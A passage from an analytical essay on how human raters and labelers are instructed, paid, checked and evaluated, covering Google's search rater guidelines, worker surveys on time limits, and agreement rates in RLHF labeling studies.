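Raters take a test on the guidelines before they start. The test presumably compares their answers with Google's, much as the AI laboratories screened labelers by comparing their judgments with the researchers'. Outside vendors employ the raters, who numbered about 16,000 in late 2023, according to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026).

Combining Sullivan's account of side-by-side experiments with the guideline gives roughly these steps:

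1. Google samples a set of queries and assigns them to a group of raters.
2. For each query, a rater sees the results from the current engine and from the proposed version.
3. She works out what the searcher probably wanted, and looks up anything unfamiliar. If she still doesn't understand the query, she hands the task back unrated.
4. She reviews every page in both lists. For the query "carrot cake recipe", she might consider whether the instructions are easy to follow, whether the pictures help, and whether there is a calculator for doubling the recipe.
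5. She researches the source, for instance by checking whether the cake's author has cooking credentials or good reviews on other sites.
6. She rates each page.

Google then combines the ratings, first for each query and then across the whole sample. Rijo cites 2023 court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, who said the result is an "information satisfaction" score from 0 to 100. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by about half a point. Because such a large change would move the score so little, even a small bias that raters share could matter.

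Comparing two versions removes some errors. A rater who is strict about everything lowers both scores, so the difference between them stays about the same. But if raters as a group misjudge one type of page, such as forum threads, the error remains whenever the proposed change shows more pages of that type.

### One recipe on both scales

One of Google's example queries is "is egg salad healthy". Google explains that people who type this want health information, such as the calories and fat in egg salad and how healthy its usual ingredients are. A recipe without nutritional information doesn't answer the question, even if it is for a healthier version of the dish. Suppose a rater gets a page with a recipe for "healthier" egg salad made with yogurt. The page has clear steps and original photographs but no nutritional information.

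The Page Quality rating doesn't depend on the query. The page exists to teach a recipe, and it does no obvious harm. The rater first has to guess how visitors will use it. If they only want something to make for lunch, the topic isn't YMYL, and a well-made recipe can get a High rating. If some of them choose it because a doctor told them to eat less fat, the word "healthier" is a health claim, and the rater should want evidence for it. Google's test of whether people would ask an expert or a friend doesn't settle this, because some visitors would ask an expert and others would ask a friend.

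The Needs Met rating depends on the query. The top level, Fully Meets, is for queries where almost everyone wants the same specific page or fact. Highly Meets is for very helpful results, and Moderately Meets is for helpful ones. Slightly Meets is for results that are less helpful or that help only with an unlikely reading of the query. Fails to Meet is for results useless to all or almost all users.

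Second, the rater guesses whether the question has a single answer. Google says a simple factual query is one where most people would agree on an answer of a sentence or two. "Is egg salad healthy?" probably isn't such a query, so no result for it should be rated Fully Meets.

The third is what the searcher meant by "healthy". Someone trying to lose weight wants to know about calories, while someone with high cholesterol wants to know about the eggs. The difference doesn't matter for a recipe without nutritional information, but a page with a calorie count would be useful to the first person and nearly useless to the second.

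Last, the rater has to guess how many of the people who typed the query would want a recipe.

| The rater's estimate | Needs Met rating |
|---|---|
| A fair number, as a reasonable secondary aim | Moderately or Highly Meets |
| Very few | Slightly Meets |
| Almost nobody | Fails to Meet |

Google rules out the first row for this query by saying that a recipe without nutritional information is not a "reasonable minor intent". Without this example, a rater could have defended the first row by citing Google's general advice to lean toward treating possible aims as reasonable. Raters must still choose between the other two rows. Google concedes that people may want a recipe as a next step, which favors Slightly Meets, but a rater who thinks nobody wants one yet could choose Fails to Meet.

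The same page can therefore get a High rating for quality and one of the two lowest ratings for usefulness. Raters can't ask the person who typed the query, who could confirm or correct most of these guesses.

### From 161 pages to 182

Copies of Google's rater guidelines leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, according to Rijo. In 2013 Google released a 43-page abridgment of the 161-page text that raters used, and in 2015 it published the full document. The page counts below come from Rijo and from two reports by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022) and a later one from 2024.

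| Edition | Pages | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 160 | First full public edition, rewritten for mobile search |
| 2020 | 175 | New guidance on dictionary and encyclopedia results |
| October 2021 | 172 | Clearer definition of Lowest quality, updated advice on researching reputation |
| July 2022 | 167 | YMYL refocused on topics where accuracy prevents significant harm |
| November 2023 | 168 | Simpler Needs Met definitions, more on forums and short videos |
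| March 2024 | 170 | Significant factual errors became a sign of an untrustworthy page |
| January 2025 | 181 | New rules on spam and AI-generated pages |
| September 2025 | 182 | Revised YMYL definitions, examples of AI Overviews (AI-written summaries in the search results) |

Google called the last of these revisions minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Rijo still listed that revision as the current edition in October 2026.

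Once Google published the guidelines, website owners could study the same text as the raters. In 2018, Google told raters to consider the reputation of a page's author as well as the site's. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its search quality rating guidelines* quoted an observer, Jennifer Slegg, who advised site owners to improve their author biographies. The current edition warns raters about AI-generated articles with invented author profiles. Publishers could learn from the guidelines which signs of trust to imitate, though that may not be why the invented profiles appeared.

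Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) had one short section on automatically generated content and another on copied content. The January 2025 edition replaced them with longer rules and defined generative AI for the first time. A page now gets the Lowest rating if all or almost all of its content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated with "little to no" effort, originality or added value. If the effort, originality or added value is "low", the page gets a Low rating. The use of AI alone doesn't decide the rating, and Google says people can put a high level of effort into original artwork made with AI tools.

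A rater therefore has to distinguish "little to no effort" from "low effort" without having seen anyone make the page. Google's clues are rather weak. Leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model" identify only careless publishers. Other clues, such as containing only common knowledge or overlapping heavily with Wikipedia, also fit many dull pages that people wrote themselves. If a rater looks at several pages on a site and strongly suspects mass production, Google tells her to rate them Lowest even if she can't tell how the owner produced them. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also lets her act on a suspicion she can't check.

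### Whether more examples helped

Google adds some examples because raters find certain concepts especially challenging. In a post on how it revises the guidelines, Google said that it sometimes identifies such concepts and changes the text to improve ratings. The dictionary guidance of 2020 was one such change. Google also said that it tests all changes to make sure they have the intended effect, but the post gives no figures for how much ratings improved.

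The egg salad example at least partly closed a gap. It probably dates from January 2025, when Google expanded its advice on less common readings of a query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages*. Raters will still have to reason by analogy when a health query is about another food.

Raters need time to find comparable examples. The Page Quality part of the current edition has seven example recipe pages, spread over five pages of the guideline between pages 50 and 83, because Google sorts most examples by rating instead of by type of page. A rater who doesn't yet know how to rate an egg salad recipe has to look under Lowest, Low, Medium and Highest to find similar pages. The examples of Lowest pages alone filled about ten pages of the guideline in March 2024 and fourteen in September 2025. Some are old. One has a note saying Google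 added it in 2014, and others still use the abbreviation E-A-T, although Google added the second E in December 2022.

In November 2023, Google also removed some outdated or redundant examples (Google, 2023), which suggests that it saw a downside to keeping them.

The guideline sets two different standards for how much care a rating needs. Raters should spend a few minutes on a page's content, put a product in the shopping cart to see whether the cart works, and research the site's reputation. But they should also not "struggle with each PQ rating", and should research doubtful claims only "to the extent the task time allows". The guideline's FAQ includes the complaint "This takes a long time!", to which Google replies that practice will make raters faster. A rater in a hurry can follow the second standard and skip much of the first, though the evidence for how much time raters actually get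 comes from workers' own accounts.

A rater may also fall back on details mentioned in the examples. In explaining why one casserole recipe got only Medium, Google noted that it lacked original images and comments from users who had tried it. These are quick to check, and a rater could easily use them as a proxy for effort. Google says its steps are meant to prevent ratings based on whether a page "looks" good. The added examples probably help most with pages that closely resemble them, and with raters who remember them from training. For other pages, they give raters more text to search, and Google admits that the guideline doesn't cover every aspect of quality. It tells raters to use their judgment, even if their reason for a High or Low rating isn't in the text.

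### What Google does with the ratings

According to the current guidelines, no single rating can directly change a page's position in the results. The same passage says that ratings measure how well search engines work and help to improve them by "providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". This was already in the March 2024 edition.

Google also appears to use ratings to train its ranking systems, which need examples of good and bad results. Rijo reports that court records from the US government's antitrust case over Google's search business, in which Nayak testified, show that ratings supply some of the training data. This doesn't contradict Google's statement about single ratings. One rater's low mark doesn't change a recipe's ranking, but a model trained on many such ratings can change the ranking of recipes that no rater has seen.

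The difference between search ratings and RLHF labels is therefore smaller than Google's public statements suggest. If raters share a misreading, a ranking model could learn it, and tests based on ratings from the same guideline would show it as an improvement. Reidsma and Carletta's simulated network had the same problem when the same category was overused in both its training and test labels.

Live experiments on users can catch such errors because they don't depend on the guideline. But between 2019 and 2023, Google roughly doubled its use of both kinds of rater test, to 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 719,326 other search quality tests a year, while live experiments stayed at about 17,000.

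## What workers report about time limits, pay and answer keys

Google tells its search raters to check doubtful claims only as far as the task time allows, but its published guideline doesn't specify the number of minutes. Workers have given figures in interviews and surveys, and some have passed internal documents to journalists.

### Three minutes to audit an answer

In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg on six current contract workers who helped improve Google's AI products, including the chatbot Bard. Vendors such as Appen and Accenture employed people for this work, some for as little as $14 an hour. Internal documents gave deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Raters judged helpfulness by a six-point guideline that included how specific, current and coherent an answer was. They also had to make sure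 it contained nothing inaccurate or misleading.

The guideline made the deadline easier to meet by requiring less checking. Raters could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search, and Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google classed the error as minor, so a rater who let such an error pass had not misread the guideline. The example showed Google's raters how much one wrong date mattered, which InstructGPT's labelers had to decide for themselves. A quick search is much less reassuring for another example in the same instructions, which concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

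Google replied that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, those raters apparently didn't know what their ratings were for. The workers told Alba that they had never heard from Google directly about this work. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, they could ask questions of the people who wanted the labels only through a comments box on each task.

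Accounts differ on how strictly the deadlines were enforced. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had warned Congress that the required speed could make Bard dangerous, said an automated system flagged people who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen handled performance reviews.

For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the largest survey on the subject, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A contractor who checked facts for Google all day had five minutes per task. A rater employed by the vendor Telus had five minutes to decide whether a video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A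 former worker on the platform Outlier sometimes had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, described taking gig work in AI training after a career in government, where he had told his staff to double- and triple-check everything. His new employer calculated his performance from the time he spent, and if he ran over the time limit, the software gave the task to someone else. He considered himself a fast worker but still had to rush.

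### New instructions and unfamiliar subjects

Google has recently revised its public search guideline about once or twice a year, but instructions for chatbot work seem to change much faster. A fact checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions "back to back to back". The fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. When a company revises a guideline several times in quick succession, two careful labelers can disagree because they have read different versions.

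According to a union complaint reported by Fortune (2025), the vendor GlobalLogic manages about 1,800 people who rate, label and train Google's AI products, and one of its workers in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers the worker rated.

GlobalLogic's workers could once skip a question they didn't know enough to judge. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question that reaches someone without a scientific background. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had withdrawn this option. Android Authority quoted the new rule, which told workers to "not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand".

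A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about cardiology is clear, polite and well organized, but not whether it is correct. If she gives one score for the whole answer, a clear but wrong answer can get a high one. Labelers often replace a hard question with an easier one on their own, but here the guideline required it. The change is partly justified because Google also wants ratings of tone and presentation, which a non-expert can supply. Separate scores for presentation and accuracy would keep the two from being confused.

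More than 60% of workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because they lacked time, and 33% did so frequently every week. Long and difficult items may therefore end up with the people most willing to answer quickly. Workers who can't skip a task have to guess or work past the time limit.

Companies have also recruited workers with more expertise. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada, who studied Venezuelan data workers, argues that gig-style terms now extend even to doctors and lawyers. Expertise helps only if the tasks match it. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had wanted experts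 in particular areas of biology, then gave nearly everyone the same work. At Outlier, a reviewer with no business knowledge marked down an answer from a worker who knew the field.

### What rereading costs

The Telus rater with the long videos said he earned nothing for time beyond the estimate. At $14 an hour, a wage other Telus workers reported, a task estimated at five minutes pays about $1.17. A rater who spends three more minutes looking for a comparable example in the guideline still earns $1.17, which works out to $8.75 an hour.

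Rereading for those three minutes helps her only if somebody checks that item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one task in 20 is a hidden test and that rereading raises her chance of passing it by 20 percentage points. Rereading then prevents one failed test per 100 tasks, on average. It costs her $0.70 of unpaid time per task, or $70 per failure prevented, so it is worthwhile only if a failure would cost her more than five hours' pay. She should therefore reread if a single failure could lose her the job, but she is better off working from memory if she can fail several tests first.

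On certain Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour, and a worker who hadn't finished lost payment for the whole hour. Someone 55 minutes into such a task had a strong reason to submit whatever label she had.

Much of the reading therefore happens before the paid work starts. In Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a search marketing specialist recounts failing Google's rater tests the first time, without studying. Passing took about two weeks, with the help of practice tests that went beyond the published guideline. Many workers are not paid for this preparation. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 53% of respondents were unpaid for taking qualification tests and 26% for training. TIME reported on a study of 250 workers on five platforms that AI companies commonly use. They spent 26.8% of their time on unpaid tasks such as tests and looking for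 work, and averaged $2.15 an hour including that time.

Workers can also save time by giving the instructions to an AI model. Fortune (2023) reported that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had started using AI to do their labeling.

### How majority voting rewards the common reading

An employer who pays by the task needs to catch people who click at random, because they would otherwise earn the most. The cheapest check is to compare workers' answers. *Operating an employer reputation system* describes how this can work on Mechanical Turk. The employer's software gives a photo to two workers and pays both if they choose the same tag. If they differ, it gives the photo to a third worker, pays the two who agree and treats the other answer as wrong.

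Suppose an ambiguous instruction for tagging photos leaves workers with two possible tags. Seven in ten choose one tag, and the other three choose the intended tag. Pay depends only on agreement between workers. A worker who chooses the common tag is paid if the second worker agrees (70%), or if the second disagrees and the third agrees (0.3 × 0.7 = 21%), so she is paid 91% of the time. A worker who chooses the intended tag is paid 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51% of the time.

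Workers who notice this have a financial incentive to switch to the common answer. If two of the three workers in the minority switch, the one who doesn't is paid only 19% of the time. The agreement rate between two workers rises from 58% to 82%, so an employer who tracked only that rate would conclude that quality had improved, even though fewer labels are correct.

### Scale AI's hidden questions

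Hidden test questions with a trusted answer avoid some of this. The best-documented example comes from an early OpenAI project. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labelers to pick the best of four summaries or four continuations of a story. Scale AI, which later supplied some of InstructGPT's labelers, ran the checks:

1. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, using the researchers' description.
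2. These labelers judged a large set of items, and Scale kept those on which several of them agreed as benchmark questions.
3. Scale mixed the benchmark questions with real tasks for its freelancers.
4. It used each freelancer's answers to estimate how reliable she was, and varied the number of benchmark questions accordingly.
5. It removed freelancers who did badly.

Scale's main check required a freelancer's labels to match those of trusted labelers, though Scale sometimes also compared labels with a small number of gold labels from the researchers. The best way to pass the main check was to understand the instructions, unless the trusted labelers shared a misreading, in which case the freelancer had to share it too or risk removal.

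The method also selected the wrong questions for testing how workers interpret guidelines. Trusted labelers are most likely to disagree where a guideline has gaps or conflicts, and Scale used only questions on which they agreed. A freelancer could presumably do well on these questions and still settle every hard case by a rule of their own or a quick guess.

Ziegler and colleagues later measured how often two people chose the same Reddit summary out of four, where random choice would give 25%. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%. This is weak evidence that the labelers shared a standard of their own, since careless labelers would agree with each other even less often than with the researchers. The difference between 46% and 38% could be due to chance, and on the story task, labelers agreed more often with the researchers (44%) than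 with each other (38%).

After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The instructions told labelers to reject summaries that added information, and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, so labelers who followed the instructions would often have preferred it. But labelers also strongly preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind, and suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying because this let them "work quickly".

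The hidden benchmark questions didn't reveal this, perhaps because Scale had taken them from the outputs of the untrained model, which copied much less. As training changed the model's style, freelancers could also in principle tell these questions from the real tasks. The researchers wanted labels very quickly, so some labels from workers who labeled badly went into training before Scale identified those workers.

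An earlier version of the task was even easier to game. Labelers rated each output from 1 to 10, and when most scores fell on a few values, such as 7 and 8, they could get past the filter with simple strategies, presumably including answering 7 nearly every time.

Ziegler and colleagues did not interview the freelancers, so nobody knows how many tried to predict the checker. None of the workers quoted in the press reports and the union's survey describes doing so, but they do describe not knowing how their employers judged them. Of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 31% had been suspended. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that workers never learned the reason, because the platform feared helping scammers. A labeler who sees only which answers pass has little else to learn from. When one Outlier worker appealed against a low mark, managers called it "a numbers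 game" and advised the worker to raise the average by producing more good work.

### Projects that paid by the hour

Stiennon and colleagues cited the mismatch that Ziegler's team had found and changed how they worked with labelers. They paid by the hour, not by the comparison, so rereading the instructions no longer directly reduced a labeler's pay. They usually collected only one label per comparison, so there was usually no majority for a labeler to match. They still considered speed when selecting new labelers and fired the lowest performers.

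Labelers on this project still had to give the answer someone else expected, in this case the researcher who had set the task. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). We can't tell how much of this agreement came from hourly pay, since the researchers also gave more feedback and collected labels in large batches instead of continuously. Leaving out the labels of people who agreed less often did not improve the reward model, which casts some doubt on agreement as a test of individual workers.

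InstructGPT's researchers asked their labelers what they thought of the job, and the 19 who replied were far happier with it than the workers in the union's survey were with theirs.

| | InstructGPT's labelers | US data workers |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The researchers they worked for | A union and an advocacy group |
| Who replied | 19 people, from a team of about 40 | 160 people from 28 vendors |
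| How they were reached | Voluntary, anonymous survey | Social media and workers' networks |
| Clarity | All 19 agreed that the instructions made the task clear, 11 of them strongly | 14% found the standards for keeping their job completely clear |
| Pay | 17 agreed that it was fair | Median of $15 an hour |

The surveys' questions about clarity differed. A worker can understand a guideline perfectly without knowing what error rate will get her suspended. Each survey also probably reached an unrepresentative group. People who had left the InstructGPT project or disliked it were less likely to reply, and a survey circulated through a union's networks attracts people with complaints. The union's respondents also included content moderators and writers, whose work differs from labeling.

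The six workers Alba interviewed are a tiny sample, given that Rijo puts the number of Google's search raters alone at about 16,000. Documents support the three-minute deadline, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for how it felt to workers. Discontent over pay extended beyond those Alba interviewed, since more than 850 raters signed a petition to Google for better pay and benefits, according to Michigan Public (2023). Fear may keep some workers quiet. Six Appen raters, including Stackhouse, lost their jobs in June 2023 and alleged retaliation for organizing, though they were back at work by the end of the month.

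None of these surveys or interviews compared the workers' labels with gold labels, so they can't show whether raters who resented a three-minute limit labeled less accurately. A rater can also be content with the job and still misread an instruction for months. All 19 InstructGPT labelers who replied found their instructions clear, but labelers on that team often disagreed about which answer was better.

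## Agreement rates and shortcuts in the labels

Labels record what labelers chose, rather than what they say about their work in interviews and surveys. Researchers can count labels, compare them with their own choices and look for patterns. But labels don't include the labelers' reasons, so most patterns fit several explanations. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem when their summarization model learned to copy from the source text.

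### The model that learned to copy

The freelancers' guideline for Reddit posts was only a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. For news articles, a summary was also bad if it quoted anything that wasn't in the article word for word. The researchers supplied about 100 of their own comparisons as examples.

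To check the labels, the researchers had two members of their team answer each question in a sample that five labelers had already answered. They did this for Reddit summaries and for a second task, in which labelers chose the happiest of four story continuations.

| Who chose | Reddit summaries: same choice | Corrected for chance | Happiest continuation: same choice | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
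| Two researchers | 61% ± 5 | 0.48 | 62% ± 5 | 0.49 |
| Two labelers | 46% ± 2 | 0.28 | 38% ± 2 | 0.17 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% ± 5 | 0.17 | 44% ± 5 | 0.25 |
| Random choice | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |

The corrected figures use the formula for Cohen's kappa with a chance rate of 25%, so 46% becomes (0.46 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.28. The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but the appendix table, which has the margins, gives it as the agreement between pairs of labelers.

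The margins of error are too wide for a direct comparison of 46% with 38% to settle much. A more informative comparison is with how often researchers and labelers would have agreed if they had shared one standard and differed only in how carefully they applied it. If each person finds the summary that the standard favors with some probability and otherwise picks at random, the corrected agreement between two people is the product of their probabilities. The researchers' corrected agreement of 0.48 implies a probability of about 0.69 each, and the labelers' 0.28 implies about 0.53. A researcher and a labeler should therefore have a corrected agreement of 0.37, or choose the same summary about 52% of the time. They did so 38% of the time, and the shortfall is more than twice the combined margin of error. For the story task, the same calculation predicts 47%, close to the observed 44%.

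So labelers who picked happy continuations seem to have applied the researchers' standard less carefully, while those who picked summaries seem to have applied a partly different standard. The calculation is crude, and its prediction would be lower if researchers and labelers found different posts difficult. All these summaries came from the untrained model, so the mismatch probably existed before training made copying common.

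The researchers tested the trained model's mostly copied summaries on 1,024 posts and 1,024 articles, with three labelers choosing the best summary of each. A majority preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. A baseline that just copied the first three sentences did even better. It beat the human-written summaries for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and the trained model's summaries for 55% and 60%.

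Ziegler's team offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each dataset, they found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries paraphrased more, and only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries were accurate. The untrained model had sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate, so labelers who penalized invented information rewarded copying without intending to. If so, the labelers followed the guideline correctly, and the problem was that it didn't address copying.

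The other possibility is that some labelers took a shortcut and checked mainly for copying, which could also explain why they preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers didn't test this directly. A labeler who values accuracy and one who is in a hurry would often choose the same copied summary, so we can't tell them apart from the labels alone.

### A second look at copied news summaries

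Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labelers much more closely, yet they also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The labelers gave the copied text an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summaries 5.54. The copied text was about 50% longer, which accounted for much of the difference. The researchers estimated that it would still have scored 5.68 at equal length.

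The researchers suspected a mistake, so they read the labelers' explanations for a sample of 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, labelers had scored the copied text at least three points higher than the human-written summary. They had good reason to, since 13 of those 20 summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The human-written summaries were originally "highlights" from news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. Ziegler's labelers saw summaries from the same news dataset, so part of their preference for copied news may have been equally reasonable.

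The shortcut explanation fits the Reddit posts better. Stiennon's team found that simple copying did poorly there, whereas Ziegler's labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The first sentences of a Reddit post often introduce the people and leave out the problem. In one of Stiennon's examples, a woman has upset her intimidating boss by forgetting to hand in her schedule, but the first two sentences mention only their ages and her two jobs. The labeler gave this copied summary 7 for accuracy, 4 for coverage and 3 overall. Separate scores and better training evidently helped labelers see that an accurate summary can be a bad one, but the contrast is suggestive at best because the two projects also differed in other ways, including which posts they used.

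Stiennon's team also measured how well copying predicted labels. When two Reddit summaries came from the same small model, labelers chose the one that copied more 58% of the time, and the researchers chose it 62% of the time. The correlation with copying isn't enough to show that labelers were using a shortcut, because the people who wrote the guideline showed it too.

### Agreement in later projects

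Stiennon's labelers compared summaries in pairs, and the InstructGPT researchers split each labeler's ranking into pairs. If both projects measured agreement on these pairs, the rate expected by chance is 50% when neither answer is favored in advance.

| Who chose | Same choice | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: a labeler and a researcher | 77% ± 2 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: two researchers | 73% ± 4 | 0.46 |
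| Summaries: two researchers, after discussing the comparison | About 95% | 0.90 |
| InstructGPT: two screened labelers | 72.6% ± 1.5 | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT: two unscreened labelers | 77.3% ± 1.3 | 0.55 |

Corrected agreement between labelers and researchers on Reddit summaries rose from 0.17 in Ziegler's project to 0.54 in Stiennon's, while corrected agreement among the researchers hardly changed, at 0.48 and 0.46. This suggests that the task had not become easier and that the labelers had moved closer to the researchers' reading, as they were trained to do. The comparison is only approximate, because labelers chose among four summaries in Ziegler's project and between two in Stiennon's.

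Agreement also depends heavily on which answers people compare. In Stiennon's project, it ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two summaries from the same trained model, to about 85%, when the best labelers compared the easiest pairs. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a check in which human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time. A developer who reported 85% might have had better labelers than one who reported 70%, or might have given them easier questions.

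Some of the disagreement was random. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with Stiennon's researchers from 72% to 77%, because labelers rarely make the same random mistake on the same item.

InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, which is odd because the screened labelers had passed a test of their judgment. The unscreened group produced no training data, so it may have ranked answers that were easier to tell apart. The screening test also favored people who were alert to sensitive content, and they may have noticed conflicts that others overlooked. Or the unscreened labelers may have relied more on obvious features, such as length.

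A shared shortcut could easily produce a difference of this size. In an invented example, each labeler finds the better answer 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two labelers then agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. Now suppose they get tired of the 30% of pairs that take longest to judge and choose the longer answer in each, which is the better one 60% of the time. They agree on all of those pairs, so their agreement rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.745, or about 82%. Their accuracy falls from 85% to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.85, or about 78%.

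Low agreement can come from careful reading. Stiennon's team published a comparison that split seven labelers four to three. In the source text, a bride whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid that she will cry while shopping for a dress and offend her future mother-in-law, and she is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary covers both problems but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out the bridesmaids. The guideline put essence first and accuracy third, but deliberately gave no firm rules for trading them off. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three the accurate one, so two labelers picked at random would agree only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers selected this example because it shows the conflict clearly, and most disagreements are probably less clear-cut.

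### What labelers disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that kept every annotator's label. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores. Not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators favored opposite answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

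The researchers then read samples of the pairs that had divided annotators and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one for a pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
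| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

For instance, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Annotator mistakes could explain only a minority of the disagreements, mainly those about errors in the answers, which one person might catch and another miss. The researchers concluded that most disagreement came from individual preferences.

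That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the annotators. Someone who picks the 53-word answer may have a personal dislike of long answers, or may interpret the vague word "helpful" to mean answering quickly. A developer could settle the question of interpretation by stating how long an answer to a simple question should be, but a personal standard would need a different remedy. The causes were also somewhat hard to identify. When three of the researchers sorted 100 pairs independently, their corrected agreement was just under 0.6.

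Reward model scores tend not to reflect such disagreements. The researchers trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Training a chatbot on these predictions would therefore push it toward one side of a dispute almost as strongly as toward a consensus.

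### Labelers who disagree with themselves

If a label reflects a settled reading of the guideline, an annotator should give the same item the same label each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues tested this in *Position* (2026), using the public dataset PRISM. They found 44 cases in which an annotator had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot replied with a greeting and an offer of help.

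The researchers attributed 57% of the 44 cases to annotators having no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 32%, they thought annotators had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Confusion about the task probably explained 9%. In one of these cases, the chatbot had only repeated the user's message, and the same person gave it 47 points one time and 1 another.

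In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated requests that meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technical version of the same request.

The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. If a developer used such verdicts to decide what a chatbot should refuse, its refusals would differ noticeably depending on whose labels counted.

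Nobody had gold labels for these requests, so it isn't clear which verdicts were right. Someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent, so part of the link between consistency and severity may come from how the researchers measured it. Ghafouri's team rejected inattention as a full explanation, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They left open whether filtering would improve a reward model, though it had not done so in Stiennon's project.

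Consistency tests also miss some problems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any such test, even if the designers meant something broader. To detect this, a developer would have to ask annotators how they understand the word, or check whether groups of annotators use it differently.

### Longer answers

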